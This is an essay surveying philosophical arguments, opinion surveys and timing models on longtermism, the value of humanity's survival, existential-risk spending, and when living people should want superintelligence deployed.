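Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should increase the number of happy lives ever lived. He favours the other, which is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. On this view, trying to sustain humanity is the appropriate response to that value. People often think of endangered species this way. They would regret the loss of the last tigers without believing that twice as many tigers would be twice as good.

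Frick connects this to the intuition of neutrality, the common belief that adding a happy person, such as the couple's third child, makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy", because a supposedly neutral addition can cancel out a real harm. Suppose Ann is the only person, and her life is worth 5. Adding Ben, whose life is worth 1, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Now suppose that both lives are worth 4 instead. This is better than 5 and 1, because the total is higher and they share it equally, so it can't be worse than Ann living alone with a life worth 5. Yet Ann has gone from 5 to 4, and the only other change, adding Ben, was supposed to be neutral.

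Greediness is a particular problem in the case of extinction, which combines billions of deaths with a vast number of missing births. If the missing births are neutral in this way, they might cancel the badness of the deaths. Frick's second reason lets someone keep her intuition about the third child and still have a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on counting births, though it doesn't solve Broome's puzzle.

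That reason concerns the long term, since the aim is for humanity to last. It differs from the strong longtermist's premise, because humanity survives whether it has a million members or a trillion. Many people seem to care about survival in this sense. In the conference poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people prefer a longer human history with fewer people alive at once, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter history with more people alive at once. They take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the well-being of its members.

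The final value of humanity is a better reason to prevent extinction than to prevent other existential catastrophes. Humanity would survive under a permanent tyranny, so someone who objects to it must also care about how people live.

### Other values that need people

In *Existential risk as common cause*, the researcher Gavin Leech, posting as technicalities (2018), argued that a person who cares most about something quite different, such as art, also has a reason to prevent extinction. If art is good in itself, and extinction would destroy all art and prevent any more, then reducing the risk of extinction is good. The same reasoning works for friendship, knowledge, justice and a great many other values. His list of examples, borrowed from Caspar Oesterheld, includes abundance and wisdom, but also racism and social parasitism.

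This establishes very little, as Leech recognises. Someone who loves art also has a reason to build a museum, which might do more for art than preventing extinction. He thinks preventing extinction would do more if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and we can do something about it, because one lifetime spent promoting art could hardly outweigh all the art of the future. This reasoning requires giving reasonable weight to future lives. An art lover therefore needs a longtermist premise to conclude that she should put humanity's survival first, though not to conclude that she should want humanity to survive.

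Leech also lists people who can ignore the argument: egoists, people who put those close to them ahead of any number of strangers, anyone more than 99% confident that nothing can be done, and anyone who thinks that life is bad on the whole. He also exempts a larger group, people who *honour* a value instead of *promoting* it, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth herself. She has no duty to maximise the number of true statements made in the next thousand years, so she has not failed to honour honesty if the world ends.

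He nearly exempted people with person-affecting views as well, but decided that they probably have to act if the chance of extinction within a lifetime is high enough, perhaps 1%. Their reason to act would then be the familiar one of protecting people alive now.

A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning can support extinction, since suffering is bad in itself and extinction would end all suffering and prevent any more. Leech replied that hardly anyone's main value is the absence of something bad. Another commenter answered that people agree more that cruelty and injustice are bad than they do about most of the goods on the list, which leaves open how much weight each deserves. The argument also depends on the claim that the future will probably contain more good than bad, which a long list of values can't establish.

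### Caring less about the far future

Some philosophers accept that we should do more for future generations but deny that people a million years from now matter to us as much as people alive now. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener first rejects the idea that time itself makes the difference. If the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would still have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow.

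Riedener also doesn't think that distant family ties are enough to justify giving far-future people little weight. Mogensen has suggested that our generation may be less closely related to generations further in the future, much as you are less closely related to a great-grandchild than to a grandchild. Riedener replies that even your most distant descendant can't be less related to you than a stranger is. He argues that we ought to care a good deal about strangers in Ukraine, and that if a quadrillion such strangers were at stake, their interests would still outweigh almost everything.

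Riedener gives two other reasons, one of which concerns authenticity. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen although she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. Her work expresses values she doesn't appreciate. He thinks people in a million years will live so differently that we would be in a similar position if we worked for their benefit. They might sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which someone moves magnets around the audience. We can't appreciate such things or even guess what they will be, so we can only aim at these people's welfare in the abstract.

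His other reason concerns how much meaning a good life adds to the lives of the people who made it possible. In his example, Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the resulting child, who has a very good life. Even if both were necessary for that life, it adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because the child's friendships and virtues reflect her care and judgment. An AI safety donor is in roughly Egan's position relative to someone living a million years from now, except that far more chance events lie between them.

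Riedener concludes that we often ought to act for living people, even when a longtermist project would do much more good in expectation. He believes that living people sometimes take priority over any number of far-future people, because if future people merely counted for less, enough of them would still outweigh the living. His objection applies only to strong longtermism. He says his view is compatible with making the long-term future a key priority, and that the United States should probably spend more on AI safety.

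He counts people in the next couple of hundred years as contemporaries, and by the far future he means people living ten thousand or more years from now. So his argument hardly applies to concern for grandchildren, and it doesn't apply to much of the 450 years in the earlier calculation.

The argument against caring about the far future itself is weaker. It assumes that a good life consists partly of particular things such as friendship and achievement, and Riedener concedes that if only pleasure mattered, we could care authentically about future pleasure. The argument also seems to apply less to preventing a disaster than to designing a future. A parent protects a newborn without knowing what the child will grow up to love, and this does not seem inauthentic. Riedener accepts that we may genuinely care about our species' long-term flourishing, but he doubts that this could outweigh all nearer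 concerns, because its importance would no longer depend on the number of future people.

### What ordinary people think

Shulman and Thornley reject strong longtermism as a basis for public policy partly because they believe that most people have only limited concern for the existence of future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested something close to this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The participants were also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, which is at most weak support for the total view.

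In their main experiment, based on Parfit's comparison, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British adults to one of five versions. In the basic version, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first, so choosing the second means finding extinction *uniquely bad*, worse by more than the extra deaths can explain. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

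| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. The zebra version supports this, since fewer people grieve for individual zebras. The evidence from the sterility version, which resembles Scheffler's infertility scenario, is mixed because the American figure of 29% was not significantly higher than the 19% in the basic version.

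In the reminder, participants read that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe but none after extinction, and they were asked to take this into account. Some of the increase may come from people following the hint. In the utopia version, the future was very long and had no war, crime or sadness, so the 77% doesn't measure what people think about a future like the present. In the first study, participants expected the future to be only about as good as today.

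Among 196 Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the utopia version. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, who all named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the basic version and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. This judgment may have motivated them to take up the cause, or they may have learned it afterwards in a movement where Parfit's argument is well known.

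More recent studies asked how much people think society should do. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. Between 66% and 70% of each group said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The strongest reasons people gave for thinking it bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. These are close to reasons that Ord and Scheffler discuss, and only the last concerns the victims alone.

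In the first American group, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when the 2024 group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People seem to treat preventing extinction as one priority among several, much as a weak longtermist would. However, the 2024 question was about extinction in the next hundred years, so participants might have been thinking of their own children.

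The numbers people gave are difficult to take at face value. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In the first American group, 71% set the required chance above their own estimate, although 63% had agreed that extinction risk should already come first, so at least a third must have done both. The median participant in that group also believed the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11%. Ord puts the actual figure below a thousandth of 1%.

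Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million people, which lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. It had no significant effect on how people divided resources between extinction risk and current problems. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those who had no training.

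## Where longtermist and present-generation priorities differ

Parfit's original comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to consider the difference between peace and the first war greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more. For someone who counts only these deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. A longtermist who expects 10¹⁴ future people also counts the loss of all of them in the second step, if the survivors of the first war would have rebuilt. The second step is then more than 12,000 times as bad as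 the first.

The proviso matters because a longtermist should agree with Parfit only if she thinks recovery is more likely than not. If the survivors had only a one-in-three chance of rebuilding, the first war would destroy two thirds of the expected future, and the second would destroy one third more. Either way, improving the chance of recovery is worth far more to her than to someone who counts only people alive today.

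### Refuges and nuclear war

A *pure longtermist good* improves humanity's long-term prospects but does little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation.

Suppose a government spends $16.5 billion on refuges for 10,000 people, and the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone outside them over the next ten years is 0.1%. The refuges save ten present lives in expectation, at $1.65 billion each, or about 140 times what the US Department of Transportation will pay to save a life. If the occupants would have a 10% chance of rebuilding, the refuges also save 10 billion expected future lives, at $1.65 each. These inputs are invented, but changing any of them tenfold would still leave an enormous gap between the cost per present life and the cost per future life.

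Other preparations for recovery appeal to both groups. Ways of producing food when smoke blocks the sun, for example, would help civilisation recover from a nuclear war and keep a great many living people from starving.

Preventing nuclear war ranks higher among present-generation priorities than among longtermist ones. The table uses Ord's estimates for the next century and Shulman and Thornley's assumption that each event would kill 5 billion people.

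| Danger | Chance of the event | Expected deaths | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 500 million | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 250 million | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 150 million | 3% |

Nuclear war accounts for half as many expected deaths as AI and more than engineered pandemics, but it poses only a hundredth as much existential risk as AI and a thirtieth as much as pandemics. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a strong longtermist government with a fixed budget would move some money from nuclear projects to AI and pandemic projects that cost too much to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

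They add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other disasters, or damage the societies that go on to shape the future. These indirect effects could easily matter more than the direct risk. If a full-scale war made a later existential catastrophe 20 percentage points more likely, it would add one percentage point to existential risk, ten times Ord's direct figure. I know of no good way to estimate the actual increase, so nuclear war's low ranking on the longtermist list is less secure than it appears in the table.

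Here is how the two lists compare:

| Work | Counting only people alive today | Counting the far future |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | High, if the danger is likely to arrive soon | High, often the highest |
| Pandemic defence | High, partly because it prevents smaller pandemics too | High, especially against the most extreme pathogens |
| Preventing nuclear war | High | Lower, unless the indirect effects are large |
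| Refuges | Very low | High |
| Preventing a permanent dictatorship | Depends on how soon it might begin | High, because it could last for millennia |
| Settling the rights of future digital minds | Very low | Possibly very high |
| Preventing vast suffering in the far future | None | The highest, for some |

Longtermists and people focused on the present generation both want to prevent pandemics, but they may disagree about whether current spending is adequate. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, but Shulman and Thornley think much of that spending does little against the worst biological threats. Someone worried about another COVID-19 might still be satisfied with it.

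### Making a surviving future better

The last three rows of the table concern what the future is like if humanity survives. A lasting change to what that future is like is called a *trajectory change*. In his essay series on "better futures", MacAskill argues that longtermists should give such changes about as much priority as preventing catastrophe. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving means avoiding futures with almost no value, such as those that follow human extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing means improving the futures in which we avoid those disasters.

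In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability that we survive this century, and *F* is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach. His example sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which is close to what he believes. The expected value is then 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every threat to survival.

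The ratio between the two gains is

*S*(1−*F*) ÷ *F*(1−*S*).

Surviving and Flourishing are equally large problems when the chance of survival (*S*) equals the share of what is possible that we can expect a surviving civilisation to achieve (*F*), for example when both are 80%. If *F* is 10%, Flourishing is nine times as large a problem even when *S* is only 50%. So MacAskill's conclusion about scale comes mostly from his low estimate of *F*. He thinks a flourishing future is a narrow target that later generations are unlikely to hit on their own, though a future that achieves only 10% of what is possible could still be wonderful compared with today.

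MacAskill also points out that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated or badly run, so its future is probably worse than average. Saving such a world is worth less than the simple product implies.

People who care only about the living have little reason to worry that the future will be wonderful but not as good as it could be, because hardly anyone alive today would feel cheated by that outcome. MacAskill agrees that most people care much more about avoiding catastrophe, for selfish as well as moral reasons. He sees this as a reason for longtermists to work on Flourishing, because others will neglect it.

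His suggested projects include preventing a small group of people from taking power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and making better decisions about space settlement and the rights of digital beings. The first would clearly benefit people alive today, but only during their lifetimes. If a dictatorship began tomorrow and lasted ten thousand years, they would experience about forty years of it on average, or 0.4%. Someone who counts only their interests would consider a tyranny that collapsed when the last of them died just as bad as one that lasted forever.

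The two kinds of work overlap. Preventing a permanent dictatorship counts as existential-risk reduction on Ord's definition, even though MacAskill puts it under Flourishing. Working to make a good future excellent is further from what most people mean by existential-risk reduction.

MacAskill considers tractability the best objection to his view. He is not confident that work on Flourishing should come first, because it is unclear how much anyone can do.

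### The March 2025 debate

Five months before MacAskill published the series, the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating the same choice. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked whether the next person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction than by increasing the value of futures where we survive. Readers answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image and gives no overall figure in the text. Of the 21 people whose votes appear beside their comments near the top of the thread, 15 leaned towards improving the future and six towards preventing extinction, though people who explain their votes may not be typical of all voters.

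Tremlett also defined "our extinction" unusually, as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. If AI systems killed every human and survived, that would not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but voted for improving the future because he expected some kind of intelligent life to survive an AI catastrophe. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted for preventing extinction. Somebody who wanted more money for AI safety could therefore have voted either way, so the split is weak evidence of which projects people would fund.

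The people who favoured preventing extinction mostly argued that they didn't know how to do the alternative, increasing the value of futures. Nick Laing asked for an example of a project from twenty years ago that had aimed at the far future and still mattered. Davidmanheim (2025) made a similar case in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, arguing that long-term trajectories are complex and that we lack empirical evidence about how to influence them. Another commenter thought extinction was one of the very few events whose effects we could expect to last.

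Tremlett worried about aiming for the wrong future. A century ago, he would have accepted some visions that would probably look bad to him today, whereas most moral views at least recommend avoiding extinction. In his essay, MacAskill addresses this worry by proposing that people aim for "viatopia" instead of a particular utopia. Viatopia is a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes its major decisions thoughtfully. Aiming for it reduces the danger of locking in a mistake, though it makes the target even harder to recognise.

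Ozzie Gooen raised a political problem with efforts to improve the future. Nearly everyone gains from avoiding extinction, but people who want different improvements have to compete with each other. If utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe for their own aims, everyone else gets 5% less. Derek Shiller thought few people were working on how to reach a worthwhile future. When someone replied that political movements of every kind try to steer humanity in a better direction, Shiller answered that they mostly assume the world will go on working as it has for the past fifty years.

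jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, doubted that the debate was worth having, because few projects predictably help with only one of the two aims. That seems right for much AI work. It is less true of refuges, which mainly help humanity to survive, or of laws about the treatment of digital minds.

### Preventing future suffering

Some longtermists worry most that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, a danger known as an *s-risk*. MacAskill accepts that reducing this risk could be the top priority, depending on one's values and on what anyone can do about it.

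Several people in Tremlett's thread thought so. Canaan Zhou, who believes that only suffering matters in itself, saw nothing bad about extinction as such. Others worried mainly about digital minds, meaning conscious software. JackM thought these minds would account for most of the value in the far future. He couldn't tell whether they would flourish or suffer, so he considered survival worth roughly nothing in expectation. Dylan Richardson replied that a mind people create to be useful might well enjoy being useful. JackM pointed to factory farming, where the way people use animals hurts them even though people don't set out to hurt them.

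Michael St Jules reached a similar priority for a different reason. He sees no value in making sure that future beings exist. He thinks preventing extinction helps the billions who would otherwise die in it, while improving the future could help an astronomical number of beings who will exist if we survive. His position partly resembles the person-affecting views that count everyone who will exist anyway. It supports a longtermism that does not put survival first, although such views are often thought to weaken longtermism.

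The two priorities can conflict. John Salter expected the far future to be bad on balance, which would mean that preventing extinction makes things worse. When another commenter asked why he didn't try to make extinction more likely, he answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules against lying and killing people. Someone who counts only people alive today faces no such conflict, because the catastrophe would kill those people whatever the far future is like.

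### The overshoot argument

If the future is likely to be good, the usual longtermist argument has the opposite problem, which is that it justifies too much, or "overshoots," as Shulman and Thornley put it. The argument starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and it is supposed to show that governments should do more about catastrophes. But the premise also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in existential risk.

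The one-in-a-million programme described earlier would save 100 million expected future lives. At $11.8 million each, those lives would be worth about $1,200 trillion, nearly forty times the annual output of the American economy. Shulman and Thornley tell longtermists not to make this calculation when they advise governments, because it combines a longtermist count of lives with a price meant for ordinary safety rules.

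Shulman and Thornley also describe what a strong longtermist government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop developing technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Strict limits on new technology might also deprive living people of cures for their diseases. A democratic government that tried all this would lose most of its support, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies cannot base their policy on the longtermist argument.

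Ord disagreed. He argued that many people believe everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, without being committed to giving up nearly everything for strangers abroad. Someone can likewise believe that people matter equally regardless of when they live and still accept limits on the sacrifices morality demands. The limits could be especially strict on what we may force others to give up. Longtermists might also hold back because they are unsure of their moral views or oppose coercion, and they can consider whether a policy is feasible.

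Ord doubted that longtermists had made any serious proposals that overshoot. He thought his own long-term target for spending on existential risk, perhaps 1% of the world's income, was not too different from the $400 billion programme. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion covers a decade. As a share of national income, Ord's target is nearly eight times as large, though still far less extreme than building underground colonies and eliminating public parks.

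Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't lead to excessive spending, but he objected that a government can't use those arguments to decide how much a project must reduce risk per billion dollars to be worth funding.

Cost-benefit analysis provides such a threshold, but Thornley overstates this advantage. A minister who uses it still has to guess how much the project reduces risk, and a tenfold error in that guess matters as much as a tenfold error in the threshold. Governments also set budgets for defence and the arts without a principle that determines the exact amount. So the overshoot argument gives democracies a good reason to reject strong longtermism as a rule for public spending, but a weaker reason not to give the future some extra weight.

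### What citizens would pay for the future

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject most refuges, but Shulman and Thornley offer a way to justify funding them without the government becoming longtermist. They adopt the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein's proposal that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley call this *altruistic willingness to pay*.

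American agencies and courts have previously considered the value people place on things they may never use themselves. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to buildings for disabled people, it noted that the rules would be worthwhile even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies on average to support them. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on the existence of wilderness they may never visit.

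One objection is that concern for future generations should cancel out, because someone who cares about a neighbour's benefits presumably cares about her taxes too. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations will not pay for the refuges we build, so there is no tax on them to subtract from the benefits. Another objection is that people who care about the future can give to charity, but many may be willing to contribute only if others do too, which a government can guarantee.

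If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the total is

$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year,

which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges. It would pay for the $16.5 billion programme in the earlier example.

Nobody has shown that people would pay even five dollars. The surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite measure whether people think extinction is bad and happy lives are good, not what they would give up. By Chevalier's estimate, the refuges would cost more in two years than the United States has ever spent on asteroid defence, which also protects living people. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists can persuade more people, as environmentalists did when their fringe movement grew into a major cause in about six decades. They may be right, but refuges lack the appeal of the forests that environmentalists protect.

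This proposal still counts only the preferences of living people. Future generations matter to the extent that citizens care about them, so if nobody cared, the government would build no refuges. But the policy no longer rests only on people's interest in their own safety, because funding for refuges depends on voters holding a weak form of longtermism.

### Would a cost-benefit policy achieve almost as much?

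Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist one. If so, the differences between the two lists would hardly matter for public policy. They argue that the best projects for reducing existential risk, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, also cheaply save the lives of people alive today, so both governments would fund them. They expect any further spending to achieve much less, partly because safety measures make each other less useful.

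They illustrate this with made-up numbers for engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Safer research would halve the first number, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Adding the other lowers it to 0.25%, so whichever measure comes second removes only half as much risk as it would alone.

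The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish the claim. Suppose only one of the two measures passes the cost-benefit test. The cost-benefit government removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and the longtermist government removes 0.75, so the first achieves two thirds as much as the second. It would achieve "almost as much" only if the measures that fail the test were also considerably weaker than those that pass. Shulman and Thornley say that they are, but their support is a graph on which they place projects by judgement, and they describe it as provisional and not to scale.

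Safety measures can also make each other more useful. A monitoring system that detects a new virus in its first week does little good unless somebody has protective equipment or a vaccine ready.

Todd's rough model, in which each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, is another way to check the claim. Suppose a cost-benefit policy raised the world's spending on existential risk from 0.001% of its income, the most that Ord thinks it spends now, to 0.1%, a little below the American programme's share of national income. Suppose a strong longtermist policy raised it to 10%. The first policy multiplies spending by 100 and the second by 100 twice over, so in this model the first does half as much good. For the claim to hold, returns would have to fall faster than in Todd's model. They might if the field soon ran out of good projects, but nobody has the data to tell whether they would.

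Shulman and Thornley's argument is stronger when they compare their policy with the present situation. They estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI when they wrote, so even a modest government programme could pay for work that nobody was doing. They add that countries could jointly fund the replacement of fossil fuels, which would also reduce existential risk because severe climate change would make other disasters more likely.

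A longtermist might accept all of this and still find the remaining gap intolerable. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and the cost-benefit policy leaves existential risk just 0.01 percentage points higher than the alternative, 10 billion expected lives are lost. She should still compromise, because no democracy is likely to adopt the alternative.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should make a lasting commitment to the cost-benefit policy, including whatever citizens are willing to pay for the future, and should not lobby in private for anything beyond it. They should keep to this even after governments have funded every project that passes the cost-benefit test. Otherwise, other citizens would have reason to fear that longtermists in government will sacrifice them for the future, and might shut longtermists out of policy altogether. The commitment applies only to politics. Longtermists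 could still try to change voters' minds, and a private foundation could still build the refuges with its own money.

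## When present people's interests favour taking the risk

Longtermists and people who consider only those alive today both want to prevent extinction, but they may disagree about refuges, and more sharply about a dangerous technology that might also stop people from dying of old age. Nearly everyone alive today will die within a century, even if humanity lasts another million years. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cure ageing, living people might gain from building it soon despite a large risk that it kills them. A longtermist can wait for a safer version, because she cares much less about which generation gets the cure first.

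### The expected-years rule

Suppose a person has *L* years left to live. A new technology will either kill her at once, with probability *r*, or succeed and give her *M* years. Her life expectancy is *L* years without it and (1−*r*)*M* years with it, so she gains expected years when

(1−*r*)*M* > *L*, which means *r* < 1 − *L*/*M*.

If she has 40 years left and the technology would give her 60, she gains at any risk below 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it would give her 1,400 years, she gains at any risk below 97%.

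Both the 40 and the 1,400 come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. Bostrom gets the 40 much as Lewis got his figure for remaining life, by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that death rate forever would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom considers this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

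Under the rule, a coin flip between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately is a fair bet. Bostrom says few people would accept that bet, so the rule probably overstates the risk most people would take.

The prospect of a much longer life also makes safety research more valuable. If someone would live another 40 years provided AI goes well, lowering the risk of disaster by one percentage point adds 0.4 years to her life expectancy. If she would live another 1,400 years, the same reduction adds 14. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing therefore has a stronger selfish reason to fund safety research, but she may oppose any delay in building the AI.

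### Ten million years or five months

Bostrom (2003) had already compared developing technology quickly with developing it safely in *Astronomical Waste*, and concluded that total utilitarians should put safety first. The case for speed is that, even on his most conservative estimate, each second's delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could plausibly delay settlement by only years or decades. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk equals the loss from a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom therefore judged a one-point cut in existential risk to be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

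That figure depends on a very long future. If humanity lasted only a million years, the same cut would be worth a delay of 10,000 years, which is still far longer than any pause in AI development anyone has proposed.

For people alive now, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five months. Someone with an average of 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, if that chance stays constant. A year's delay therefore gives her a 2.5% chance of losing 1,400 years, an expected loss of 35 years, or 34 after counting the year she lives while waiting. One percentage point of risk reduces her expected lifespan by only 14 years.

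In the 2003 paper, Bostrom gave this argument without the numbers. Someone who counts only present people must weigh their deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. He added that if nobody now alive will live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would then be very important but would not outweigh every other concern. But he thought it unwise to put the chance of a breakthrough in time for people now alive below 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong.

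### How long should living people wait?

Waiting makes sense only if the technology becomes safer in the meantime. In the simplest timing model in his 2026 paper, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. Living people should wait as long as a year's research adds more to their chance of reaching the longer life than a year of ordinary deaths takes away. His formula implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

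(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk falls at a rate *k*, which is about 0.105 when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
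|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where it should give 31. A reader who rebuilt the model reported the error in a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the correction matches the formula.

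In the model, if the risk is 10%, launching immediately is best for living people unless research would remove about a fifth of the risk each year. The longest waits are best when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

A longtermist with the same beliefs about AI would wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the other extinction risks humanity faces while it waits. By Ord's estimates, dangers other than AI carry a risk of about 7% per century, or 0.07% a year. If research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, a longtermist should wait until that risk is down to about 0.7%, because after that another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. Starting from a 20% AI risk, this takes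 more than thirty years, whereas the best wait for living people in Bostrom's model is eight months.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors should accept even riskier gambles, so spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company refuses to launch at a 60% risk of extinction but would launch at 40%. A technique that lowers the risk from 60% to 40% would then lead it to launch.

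### Hurry first, then pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can study the system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. After that, it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and 25% a year for the following year, before slowing down again. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause between building the system and deploying it is about nine months. If people could also speed up the stage before AGI, they should deploy 3.7 years earlier than they would have without speeding up or pausing.

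Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying depends heavily on a burst of progress after AGI arrives. Such a burst is plausible, but its rates are Bostrom's assumptions. If researchers need many years of theoretical work before they can understand an AGI system, rushing to build it achieves much less.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could backfire. Development might move to military programmes or less cooperative countries, or computer hardware might keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, which would worry a longtermist too if it meant that humanity never reached its potential. A commenter objected that most of these scenarios describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would stop progress in hardware and algorithms too. Bostrom says his models don't by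 themselves support any particular policy.

### Higher incomes and lower mortality

AI might also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports Jones's findings that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and that the planner should accept far more risk if the AI also lowers mortality.

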